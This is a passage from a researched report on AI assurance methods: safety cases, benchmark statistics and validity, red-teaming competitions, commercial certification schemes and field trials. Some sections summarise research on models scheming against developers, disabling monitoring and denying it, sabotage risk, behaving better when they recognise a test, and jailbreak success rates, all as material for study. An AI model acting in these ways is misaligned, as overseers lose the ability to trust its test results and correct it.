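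Early cases were long prose documents that few people could check. Safety engineers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, and Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis there, *Arguing Safety* (1998), gave it firmer rules and added reusable argument patterns. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, and NASA has published studies that use it. Practitioners adopted the notation largely as the university had designed it, unlike the bias audit, which lost much of its original purpose when New York turned it into law.

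### AMLAS

The usual safety argument for conventional software relies partly on tracing each safety requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Engineers cannot do this for a neural network, because it learns its behaviour from data. In response, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at York published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as AMLAS. It bases the argument mainly on how the team specifies, trains and tests the model, rather than on the code.

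AMLAS has six stages. In each one, the team produces records and uses them to fill in a GSN template, which completes one part of the argument.

| Stage | What the shuttle team does | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Describes the shuttle and route, and works out which safety requirements fall on the detector | Requirements allocated to the detector; scoping argument |
| Safety requirements | Turns "see people in time" into measurable targets for performance and robustness | Machine-learning safety requirements; validation results; requirements argument |
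| Data | Specifies, collects and checks recordings | Data requirements with a justification; separate development, test and verification sets; log of how the team made them; validation results; data argument |
| Model learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one | The model; development log; internal test results; learning argument |
| Verification | Tests the chosen model on data its developers have not used | Verification results and log; verification argument |
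| Deployment | Installs the detector and tests it inside the shuttle | Operating scenarios; log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results; deployment argument |

The wheelchair gap ought to show up at the data stage. The team has to list the kinds of pedestrian the recordings must include, justify the list, and check the recordings against it. The team would then see that forty wheelchair users are too few before training starts, when more filming is still cheap. The deployment stage deals with the remaining errors. For example, if the detector loses a person for two frames out of ten, the team records the pattern and the shuttle's designers decide how the braking system should handle it.

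In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to a similar problem. They built a pedestrian emergency-braking system in an industrial simulator, worked through every AMLAS stage and published the complete case with the code. Although they kept the operating conditions as simple as they could, they found that AMLAS gives high-level guidance and leaves the details to the team, so two competent teams could follow it and produce cases of quite different strength. AMLAS also covers only the machine-learning component, but York has since published companion guidance for the whole autonomous system.

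### Uptake in health and vehicles

In England, two National Health Service standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, already require clinical safety cases for health software, whether or not it uses AI. The manufacturer writes one and the organisation that installs the software writes another, so the triage tool described earlier would need one from its vendor and one from the hospital. Laher and colleagues consulted manufacturers of machine-learning products about whether AMLAS fitted the way they worked for *Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare* (2022). They concluded that it was clearly useful but that manufacturers would benefit from extra guidance specific to healthcare. The review did not measure whether AMLAS made products safer.

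Carmakers have moved further. UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles from 2020, requires a safety case. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. The standard gives manufacturers long lists of hazards and common mistakes to consider, and lets them choose the tests and the level of performance they will defend. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles from December 2024, also calls for an assurance argument. Simon Burton, a safety engineer with a chair at York, led that working group. Aurora, a US developer of driverless trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021 and announced that it had completed its case shortly before starting driverless deliveries in Texas in spring 2025.

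However, a framework is a list of claims the company intends to support, and the evidence mostly stays inside the company. The uptake of assurance cases in standards is therefore easy to document, but its quality is hard to judge.

### Frontier developers

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the method to frontier AI, proposing that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, set out the kinds of argument a developer might use. The simplest is inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone wanted it to. Once that stops being true, the developer can argue that its controls would prevent the harm, or that the model is trustworthy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have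 since published a template for arguing that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks, and a sketch of an argument that a company could keep control of a model that was working against it.

Google DeepMind (2025) promised a safety case for any model that reached a "critical capability level", and said it would release the model generally only after a company governance body had approved the case. At such a level, a model without safeguards could cause severe harm, for example by helping a poorly resourced group build a biological weapon. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the case supplements an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. The assessors can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones.

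They can also consider whether another company's model already offers the same capability with weaker protection, since releasing Google's would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer relied on it, protection across the industry would fall towards the weakest level.

When Anthropic published a pilot in October 2025, its staff knew of no complete assurance case from any other developer. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the risk that the company's models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would take harmful action on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think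 this was enough, so they also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one. An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw further, unpublished evidence. Both agreed with the risk estimate but doubted parts of the reasoning behind it.

At that time Anthropic's policy called for such a case only after a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a sabotage report for the model anyway. Later that month it rewrote the policy to require regular Risk Reports on all its deployed models, the first of which covered only a small number of catastrophic risks. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review and approve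 the choice of reviewer. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July includes rules on access and timing for those reviews.

OpenAI was the last to take up the method and began with training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include checking training data by hand, penalising models that cheat on tasks, storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically.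 They do not cover how the company uses models internally or releases them.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also covered those later stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). When its own staff start to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and after release it adds protections against misuse and misalignment. These measures could serve as evidence in a safety case, but to complete one, OpenAI would also need to state how much risk remains with them in place and argue that this level is acceptable.

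The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described the adoption of safety cases as still limited in November 2025, and noted that experts disagreed about whether they suit general-purpose AI at all. It also cited an analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management, few of which disclosed their full methods.

### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues' more basic complaint is that most of this work starts too late. In the cases that AI researchers have sketched, a developer trains a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions its engineers made from the first drawing onwards, and firing birds at it before release is one check among many. A safety case in the York sense begins with the design and continues until the system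 is retired.

For a language model, the developer would begin by filtering knowledge relevant to weapons out of the training data. Filtering cannot remove all of it, so the developer would also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add further safeguards because that training is imperfect too. At each step the developer would record what it did and what risk remains, and a named person or body would accept that risk. Feakins and colleagues draw such a case in GSN, with the top-level goal that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this goal into two dangers, a model that deceives its developers about its aims and a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, they argue separately about the controls during development, at release and afterwards.

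Habli helped to write AMLAS, so the critics are defending their own discipline. Their charge of lateness is still fair for the 2024 papers, as a reader can easily check. It fits current company practice less well, since OpenAI's guidelines concern training and Google updates its safety cases after release. The example's top-level goal is absolute, although safety engineers normally claim only that a risk is acceptable, and its evidence comes from published research on different systems. It therefore shows how to lay out a case, but not that any particular model is safe.

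Feakins and colleagues are least convincing on extreme harm. Safety engineers define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. If a model might end human civilisation, the severity is in effect infinite, and even a tiny probability makes the risk unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues turn to the British rule that an operator must reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the possible loss is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to it, and the rule would never allow a release. Someone still has to decide what probability of catastrophe society will tolerate, which can't be derived from engineering practice.

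### Moving targets

A safety case for a chemical plant assumes a precise specification, known hazards and parts that behave the same way each time. As Lee and colleagues point out, developers of language models have none of these. They train a model to predict the next word, then find out what it can do. A different prompt or a little further training can change how it behaves. Many tasks have no agreed correct result to test against. A company that builds on another company's model may also find that the supplier has changed it, which leaves the safety case out of date.

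Lee and colleagues offer templates for these situations. When nobody can define the correct answer, the developer argues that the system is no worse than whatever people used before. When the model keeps changing, the developer ties each claim to a live measurement and revisits that part of the case if the figure drops. Other templates cover capabilities discovered during testing and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. Their case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. No bid has a provably correct score, so human evaluators are the natural comparison.

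The templates use live measurements that can reveal when a known risk has grown, but these can't track a hazard nobody has thought of. The comparison with earlier practice also depends on how good that practice was. If a tender panel had always favoured large firms, a system that did the same would pass. Feakins and colleagues add that some hazards are foreseeable well before training ends, since developers know roughly what is in their data. Both approaches leave the developer with a weaker case that needs renewing more often. The Anthropic pilot described the risks of summer 2025, and when it appeared in October it included only limited discussion of the company's newer models.

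### Confirmation bias

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, which is a poor mindset for finding dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Safety engineers call it "paper safety" when a safety case is written to confirm a decision already made.

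Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has made a similar objection to safety cases for frontier AI. He argues that they damage people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism therefore applies to bad ones. But the Nimrod safety case was also bad, even though its industry had long experience of the method.

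It may help to estimate the risk instead of arguing for a level fixed in advance. Bowman and colleagues called their document a risk report because "safety case" would have implied that kind of argument. Their reviewers could then agree with the estimate and still criticize the reasoning, and Anthropic published both reviews. Independent review does not fully solve the problem either. The Ministry of Defence had hired an independent adviser for Nimrod, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had approved the work without checking it properly.

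As a further safeguard, Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections concern the idea's history more than its merits. A frontier developer writes the safety case for its own product with a release date in view, and paying someone to argue the other side seems cheap compared with what is at stake.

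### Whether cases make systems safer

The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is thin, even in the industries that have used them longest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this complaint in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for a NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). They identified seven claimed benefits of the method, with evidence for and against each. Publications and interviews can establish why engineers value safety cases, but they can't separate the effect of a safety case from that of the stricter regulation that usually accompanies it. Major accidents are also too rare to support a comparison between industries that use the method and those that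 don't.

A more modest test is whether writing a case changes what the developer does. For example, Bowman and colleagues report that Anthropic's pilot led them to revise their account of how a model might cause harm, and supported training changes meant to make the model's written reasoning easier to monitor. Although the company is describing its own exercise, its account is specific.

Incidents are a stronger test. Each one should contradict some claim in the developer's case or reveal a hazard that the case left out, so a developer that kept count would learn how often its arguments were wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

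## Tests of general-purpose models: from research benchmarks to paid assessments

A safety case for a language model needs evidence of how the model behaves, and most of that evidence comes from tests. Academics wrote many of these tests as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models in papers. Other tests come from red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make a system fail. Assessors now sell both kinds of test to companies that want to reassure a customer or an insurer.

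Tests serve a different purpose when they move from research to paid assessment. A researcher comparing two models needs a test that ranks them correctly, while a buyer wants to know how often one particular product will go wrong in use. The buyer's question is harder to answer, and a benchmark that ranks models well may be little help with it.

### From a benchmark to a test report

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent for customer support that can look up orders and issue refunds as well as answer questions. The retailer's insurer wants an outside firm to test the agent, and the retailer pays for the test.

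The firm first has to choose a property it can measure, such as whether the agent issues refunds that the retailer's policy forbids. It also needs to test whether customers get the refunds they are owed, just as the triage tool needed a limit on false alarms. Chatbot researchers likewise wrote separate benchmarks for excessive refusal. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones.

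Next, the firm chooses the tasks. It could draw 300 conversations at random from the retailer's records, write its own, or reuse a published benchmark. Reusing a benchmark is cheapest, but the model may have been trained on the answers. Only the random sample supports a claim about the retailer's customers.

The firm then replays the conversations on a copy of the agent with the same model version, instructions and tools as the live one. Small differences in how a test is run can change its results. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of models with those from HELM, Stanford University's large suite of benchmarks. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. On four others, which required a freely written answer to match a label exactly, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM shows the model worked examples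 first. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found, when testing agents jointly with other governments, that small changes in method could greatly change the results.

The firm can score refunds easily by checking the transaction log. To judge whether the agent explained the policy correctly, it needs a person or, more cheaply, another language model. Either will make mistakes, which affect the result. If the judge overlooks one failure in five, a test that seems to show a failure rate below 1 per cent shows only that the rate is below 1.25 per cent.

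Finally, the firm states a conclusion, which should cover only forbidden refunds by this version of the agent to customers like those in the records. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning.

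### How many tests are enough

Suppose the agent issues no forbidden refunds in 300 tests. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, it would pass any one test with probability 0.99, and all 300 with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 0.049. A clean result would therefore be unlikely, and the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, for *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate *p* comes from:

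(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is why the shuttle's maker needed 3,000 encounters. If even one test fails, considerably more are needed.

| Failures seen | Tests needed to support a rate below 1% | Tests needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
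|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

The firm has to fix the number of tests in advance. If it keeps adding tests after a failure until the total looks good enough, its real confidence is lower than 95 per cent. Even with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, an agent that handles 50,000 refund requests a month would issue 50 forbidden refunds.

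The tests also have to be independent. Assessors often get more tests from a small set of scenarios by rewording them. If the firm wrote ten versions of each of 30 scenarios, and the versions of each scenario tended to pass or fail together, it would have closer to 30 independent tests than 300. Passing every test would then rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. In 2025, researchers at UK AISI published HiBayES, a statistical package for analysing results grouped in this way.

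Comparisons between products need similar care. If one model answers 80 per cent of 500 questions correctly and another answers 84 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +9 percentage points, so a buyer who pays extra for the second model on that evidence may be buying the worse one.

### Real customers, attackers and models that notice the test

This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the firm's sample predates the retailer's decision to let other merchants sell on its site. Those merchants' customers now send 10 per cent of the refund requests, and the agent mishandles one in five of them. Its overall failure rate is therefore at least 2 per cent, twice the rate that the clean test seemed to rule out. Testing the agent on another 3,000 conversations from the old records would make the firm more confident in a figure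 that is too low.

The arithmetic is even less useful against an adversary. If 1 per cent of ordinary requests trigger a forbidden refund, someone who sends 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one. Real attackers do better because they learn from each attempt, and once they find a wording that works, they can reuse or publish it. Bengio and colleagues report, based on developers' own figures, that skilled attackers given ten tries get past models' safeguards about half the time. If the tries were independent, a 7 per cent success rate per try would be enough to produce that result.

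Red-teamers search for such attacks directly. In spring 2025 UK AISI and Gray Swan, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, invited the public to attack 22 language models. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants competing for $171,800 in prizes made 1.8 million attempts to provoke 44 harmful behaviours, and 62,000 attempts (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded. The collection of successful attacks is more useful than the success rate, which depends on who took part and how persistent they were.

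NIST, which worked with Gray Swan on a competition of this kind, found that attacks that beat more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. It also noted that models increasingly resist known attacks, which makes a fixed list of attacks a poor test. Assessors therefore have to keep finding new attacks. They can report how much effort an attack took, but not a dependable failure rate.

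A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Test scenarios are often tidier or more dramatic than real work, and models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be under evaluation. If a model behaves better in those cases, the assessor gets a good result that doesn't reflect how the model behaves with customers, much as Volkswagen's cars emitted less in emissions tests than on the road. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Assessors can make the scenarios more realistic, replay real conversations, or check the live system's logs after release, though a capable enough model might still recognise that it is being evaluated.

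### Construct validity

A firm can run 3,000 well-chosen tests and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and it applies equally to "reasoning" or "harmlessness" in a language model.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest review of language-model benchmarks so far, *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark. Nearly all 445 had at least one weakness.

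| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested, especially in work on alignment. About 12 per cent of the papers took all their tasks from whatever data was easiest to get, and another 27 per cent took some. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that pupils sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is poor evidence of how the model handles awkward numbers.

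They also examine GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems from OpenAI, and conclude that it is a generally valid test of school maths. They are more doubtful that its scores are evidence of logical reasoning. Models did markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that the original questions were in the models' training data.

The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it can't show whether commercial tests are better or worse. Still, five in six papers report no uncertainty, which makes this research a weak basis for a paid opinion.

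Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by what their makers wrote about them, while Desai and colleagues looked at models' scores. Desai's team reasoned that two tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order, and that tests of different properties should agree less. They dropped eight benchmarks that no longer separated the models or were too sensitive to formatting, and compared the other 48.

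Benchmarks for the same safety property often ranked models quite differently, particularly for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content. Two assessors could therefore each sell a "bias test" and disagree about which of two products is better. By contrast, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, so a buyer who pays for both may get the same information twice.

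Desai and colleagues separated the benchmarks that a language model grades from all the others. They found that shared format, not shared subject, predicted which benchmarks would agree.

Their most worrying example is BBQ, a bias benchmark. A typical question describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which one is strong. The passage gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ as their only bias result when they release a model, so a new model could appear less biased only because it reasons better.

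Desai and colleagues concede that weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that a test is bad. "Bias" may be several different things, and two sound tests could each measure one of them. The study also did not correct for general ability, which can make scores on tests of different subjects rise together, just as pupils who are good at physics tend to be good at chemistry. This weakens the finding about reasoning and knowledge, but BBQ is still a poor guide to bias because its scores rise with general ability, whatever the reason. Desai and colleagues have published every model's answers, so an assurance firm could, at modest cost, run its own test on some of the same models and see which benchmarks its results agree with.

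### Who develops the methods

Universities have supplied most of the theory of test validity and many standard benchmarks. HELM, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2022, is probably the most useful academic contribution to assurance, because it runs many models on the same tests under the same conditions and publishes the results. Much of the newer work on agents and dangerous behaviour comes from outside universities.

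METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people had needed. They reported the task length at which a model has a 50 per cent chance of success. The method borrows from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a question's difficulty and a candidate's ability together. The measure is useful for tracking progress, but a retailer is unlikely to accept an agent that fails half the time.

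Apollo Research, a safety lab in London, tests AI models for deception. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), its researchers gave models a goal and working files which revealed that the models' developers planned to replace them or had other aims. The researchers then checked whether the models acted on this information, for example by disabling monitoring, and whether they admitted it afterwards. Such a test can show that a model is capable of deceiving its developers under certain conditions, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

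UK AISI's most widely useful contribution may be Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations that it released in 2024. Inspect lets one group repeat another's test with the same settings, which would remove some of the differences that Desai and colleagues encountered.

MLCommons, an industry consortium with academic members, comes closest to producing a finished rating. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard. The benchmark uses about 12,000 prompts that are kept secret so that developers can't train on them, and MLCommons publishes a similar number for practice. Other models judge the answers, and MLCommons gives each system one of five grades. To get the top grade, a system must give unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the prompts, a rate that a set of this size can measure fairly precisely. But contractors wrote the prompts,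 so the figure doesn't measure how often a system fails with real users.

The academic share of this work is hard to estimate because the same people work across several institutions. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor who has also worked for UK AISI, co-wrote both Bean's review and the HiBayES paper. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), on the joint government tests, credits Australia's national science agency, a research institute and private security firms. Universities seem strongest in work that needs careful thought about measurement and weaker in work that needs access to unreleased models, whose developers mostly deal with METR, Apollo and government institutes.

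### BSI's assessment of language models

BSI, Britain's national standards body, also sells testing and certification. On 14 October 2026 it announced a service that tests applications built on language models, such as chatbots, summarisers and systems that look up documents before answering. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, testers can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant to the context and free of toxic content, and how good the summaries are. The customer receives a report on the results, strengths and areas for improvement.

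BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's data, instructions and filters, rather than only the underlying model. This is the right choice, and researchers have been slow to make it. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a finding that 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 per cent the full system. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, takes a similar approach to BSI in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*.

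Much less is public about how BSI tests models. The main text of BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* refers to "defined, measurable criteria" but does not give the criteria, the number of test questions, a pass mark or any research source. The measures resemble those in Ragas, an evaluation toolkit published in 2023 by Shahul Es and colleagues, two of them at Cardiff University. BSI does not say where its own measures come from.

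Ragas scores an answer's faithfulness by having a language model split it into separate statements and check whether each one follows from the documents the system retrieved. If the refund agent makes four statements and the policy document supports three, the score is 0.75. An agent that faithfully repeats an out-of-date policy would score 1.0, so a tester also has to check the documents.

BSI also has a more general service, *AI Performance*, which checks a manufacturer's own claims about performance, bias and robustness. Its page opens with a definition of "Verified Artificial Intelligence" that matches almost word for word the opening of a paper by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. That paper is about proving mathematically that a system meets its requirements. Nobody can yet do this for a chatbot's answers, so testing falls short of the definition.

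### The tests behind AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that also sells insurance for them. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while separate audit firms examine the client's policies and records. One of these firms is BSI, whose *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of operational controls. The standard's text is public. AIUC attached the July 2026 version to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. That version requires six kinds of outside test at least every three months.

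| Test | What the tester tries to provoke | Research named in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Responses to jailbreaks, hidden instructions and malicious tool requests | NIST's classification of attacks |
| Harmful outputs | Offensive, biased or deceptive answers, angry or distressed replies, risky advice | ToxiGen, as an example |
| Out-of-scope outputs | Talk of politics or health, for instance | None |
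| Customer-defined risks | High-risk answers listed in the client's own risk assessment | None |
| Hallucinations | Invented facts | None |
| Tool calls | Unauthorised actions, access to restricted data | None |

ToxiGen has drifted from its original purpose, which was to train and test software that detects hate speech. Researchers from universities and Microsoft built it in 2022 from about 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. It is relevant to testing an agent for offensive or biased answers, but not for risky advice or angry replies. The control on adversarial testing has fallen slightly behind the research, since it refers to the 2023 edition of NIST's classification while AIUC's own list of sources cites the 2025 edition.

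Schellman (2026), the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. Real incidents are a sensible starting point because they show what attackers and careless users actually do. But the scenarios are not a random sample of the client's traffic, so passing 3,000 of them would not show that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. NIST's point about known attacks also applies, and how much AIUC's red-teamers invent for each client probably matters more than the size of the collection.

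In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026), a manager at Schellman, describes AIUC staff finding gaps in a vendor's safeguards, helping to close them, and only then running the tests. That probably makes the agent safer, but the people who advised on the safeguards then decide how hard to attack them. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the tests cover. He advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

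AIUC has good connections to research. According to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by the security vendor Mindgard, its founders came from Anthropic, METR, the Center for AI Safety and McKinsey. A promotional website for AIUC-1 lists Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, a co-author of both the Desai study and the policymakers' guide to AI claims, among the technical contributors. Little of that work on measurement is visible in AIUC-1's testing controls. They require the tester to be qualified and independent and to record the scope, results and fixes. They set no number of tests or pass mark, and do not require evidence that a test measures what its name suggests.

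In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC suggests that a bank's evidence for high-risk uses of AI could include the test methods, conditions and data, the pass criteria, and the limitations. A buyer who relies on an AIUC-1 certificate would need the same details about AIUC's own tests to work out what failure rate, if any, the results support.

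## Field trials of assurance methods on working systems

An assurance method can look sound in a paper but be impossible to carry out in a real company. It might require assessors to interview the people who planned the system when they have since left, inspect training data that belongs to a supplier, or ask users questions they don't understand about how the system affects their work. Researchers find these problems only by trying the method on a system that someone else built for their own purposes.

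A field trial can show whether assessors can use a method, which problems they find and how many hours it takes. It rarely shows whether the system improves as a result, because that would require a comparison with similar systems that nobody assessed. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws lessons for AI from medicine, where researchers have to test treatments in stages to limit the risk to patients. Assurance is far behind medicine in testing its methods. Kim and colleagues cite a review that found about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

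### The Carnegie Mellon framework

Kim's team at Carnegie Mellon built and tried out a framework for outside assessors. The assessor starts with a responsibility matrix, a grid that sets six roles (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) against the stages of a system's life, from deciding its purpose to monitoring it after release. The assessor identifies a named person for each role, interviews them using a protocol with questions for each role and stage, and collects the data, code, models and documents.

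The next part is a maturity matrix, which gives each topic two marks, one for the process the team followed and one for the outcome, on a scale of lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. One topic is whether the system fits the way the organisation already works. If the hospital that wanted the triage tool had never looked at how its nurses sort patients now, its process would be lagging. The outcome would also be lagging if the nurses' current method turned out to suit the hospital better than the tool in every relevant respect.

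Finally, the assessor fills in a report template and gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. The other three mean the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them, or matches best practice. The recommendations come from the marking scheme, so a team marked "basic" gets the "intermediate" criteria as its next task.

The top marks are hard to tell apart. On the process side of the topic above, the main difference between an intermediate team and an industry-leading one is that the intermediate team could still learn something by asking more people or reading more documents. That is true of almost any team, so two assessors could easily disagree.

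Two of the researchers tried the framework on a tool that tagged business documents for a private firm with more than 1,000 staff. The firm had already dropped the tool, and four employees explained why. Leaders had wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, though they had little evidence that the project was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The researchers also tried the framework on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. Seven people took part, including three end-users. One of them wanted to know what effect the model had further down the line but had no way to find out.

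Kim and colleagues conclude that the document tool's failure would have cost less if the tool had been assessed at the planning stage. That is plausible, but their interviewees already knew that it had failed. An assessor who arrived in the first month would have met enthusiastic leaders and might not have heard about the same problems. The researchers also used the first system to design the marking scheme and revise the interview questions, so only the trial on the housing tool tested something close to the finished method.

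The pilots also tested only half of the method. The researchers collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so they examined the process but not the outcomes. On the framework's scale, an assessor with so little material might have to give the lowest grade because of inadequate access.

The other evidence comes from six experts in finance, the car industry and a non-profit, whom the researchers found through their own contacts. Each gave an opinion after a ten-minute presentation, so they were predicting how usable the framework would be. Most thought it comprehensive and easy to learn. One found it too high-level, another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well, and three expected mistakes from causes such as inconsistent judgement between assessors. One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. This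 last comment may matter most, since outside assessors can't use any method without access.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They say that proving the framework effective would take a randomised study over several years, comparing organisations that use it and act on its recommendations with organisations that carry on as before. They also worry that companies might adopt the framework for show. NIST helped to fund the work, as did a Carnegie Mellon centre sponsored by the accountancy firm PwC, which sells AI testing.

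### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore ran a larger trial with commercial testers. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the regulator IMDA, launched it in February 2025. By May the trial had paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that used applications built on language models. Some organisations found their own tester, and the Foundation introduced the others to one. Testers had to come from outside the organisation and test the finished application, not the underlying model. Nine of the applications were in full use, seven had a limited group of users and one was still in testing.

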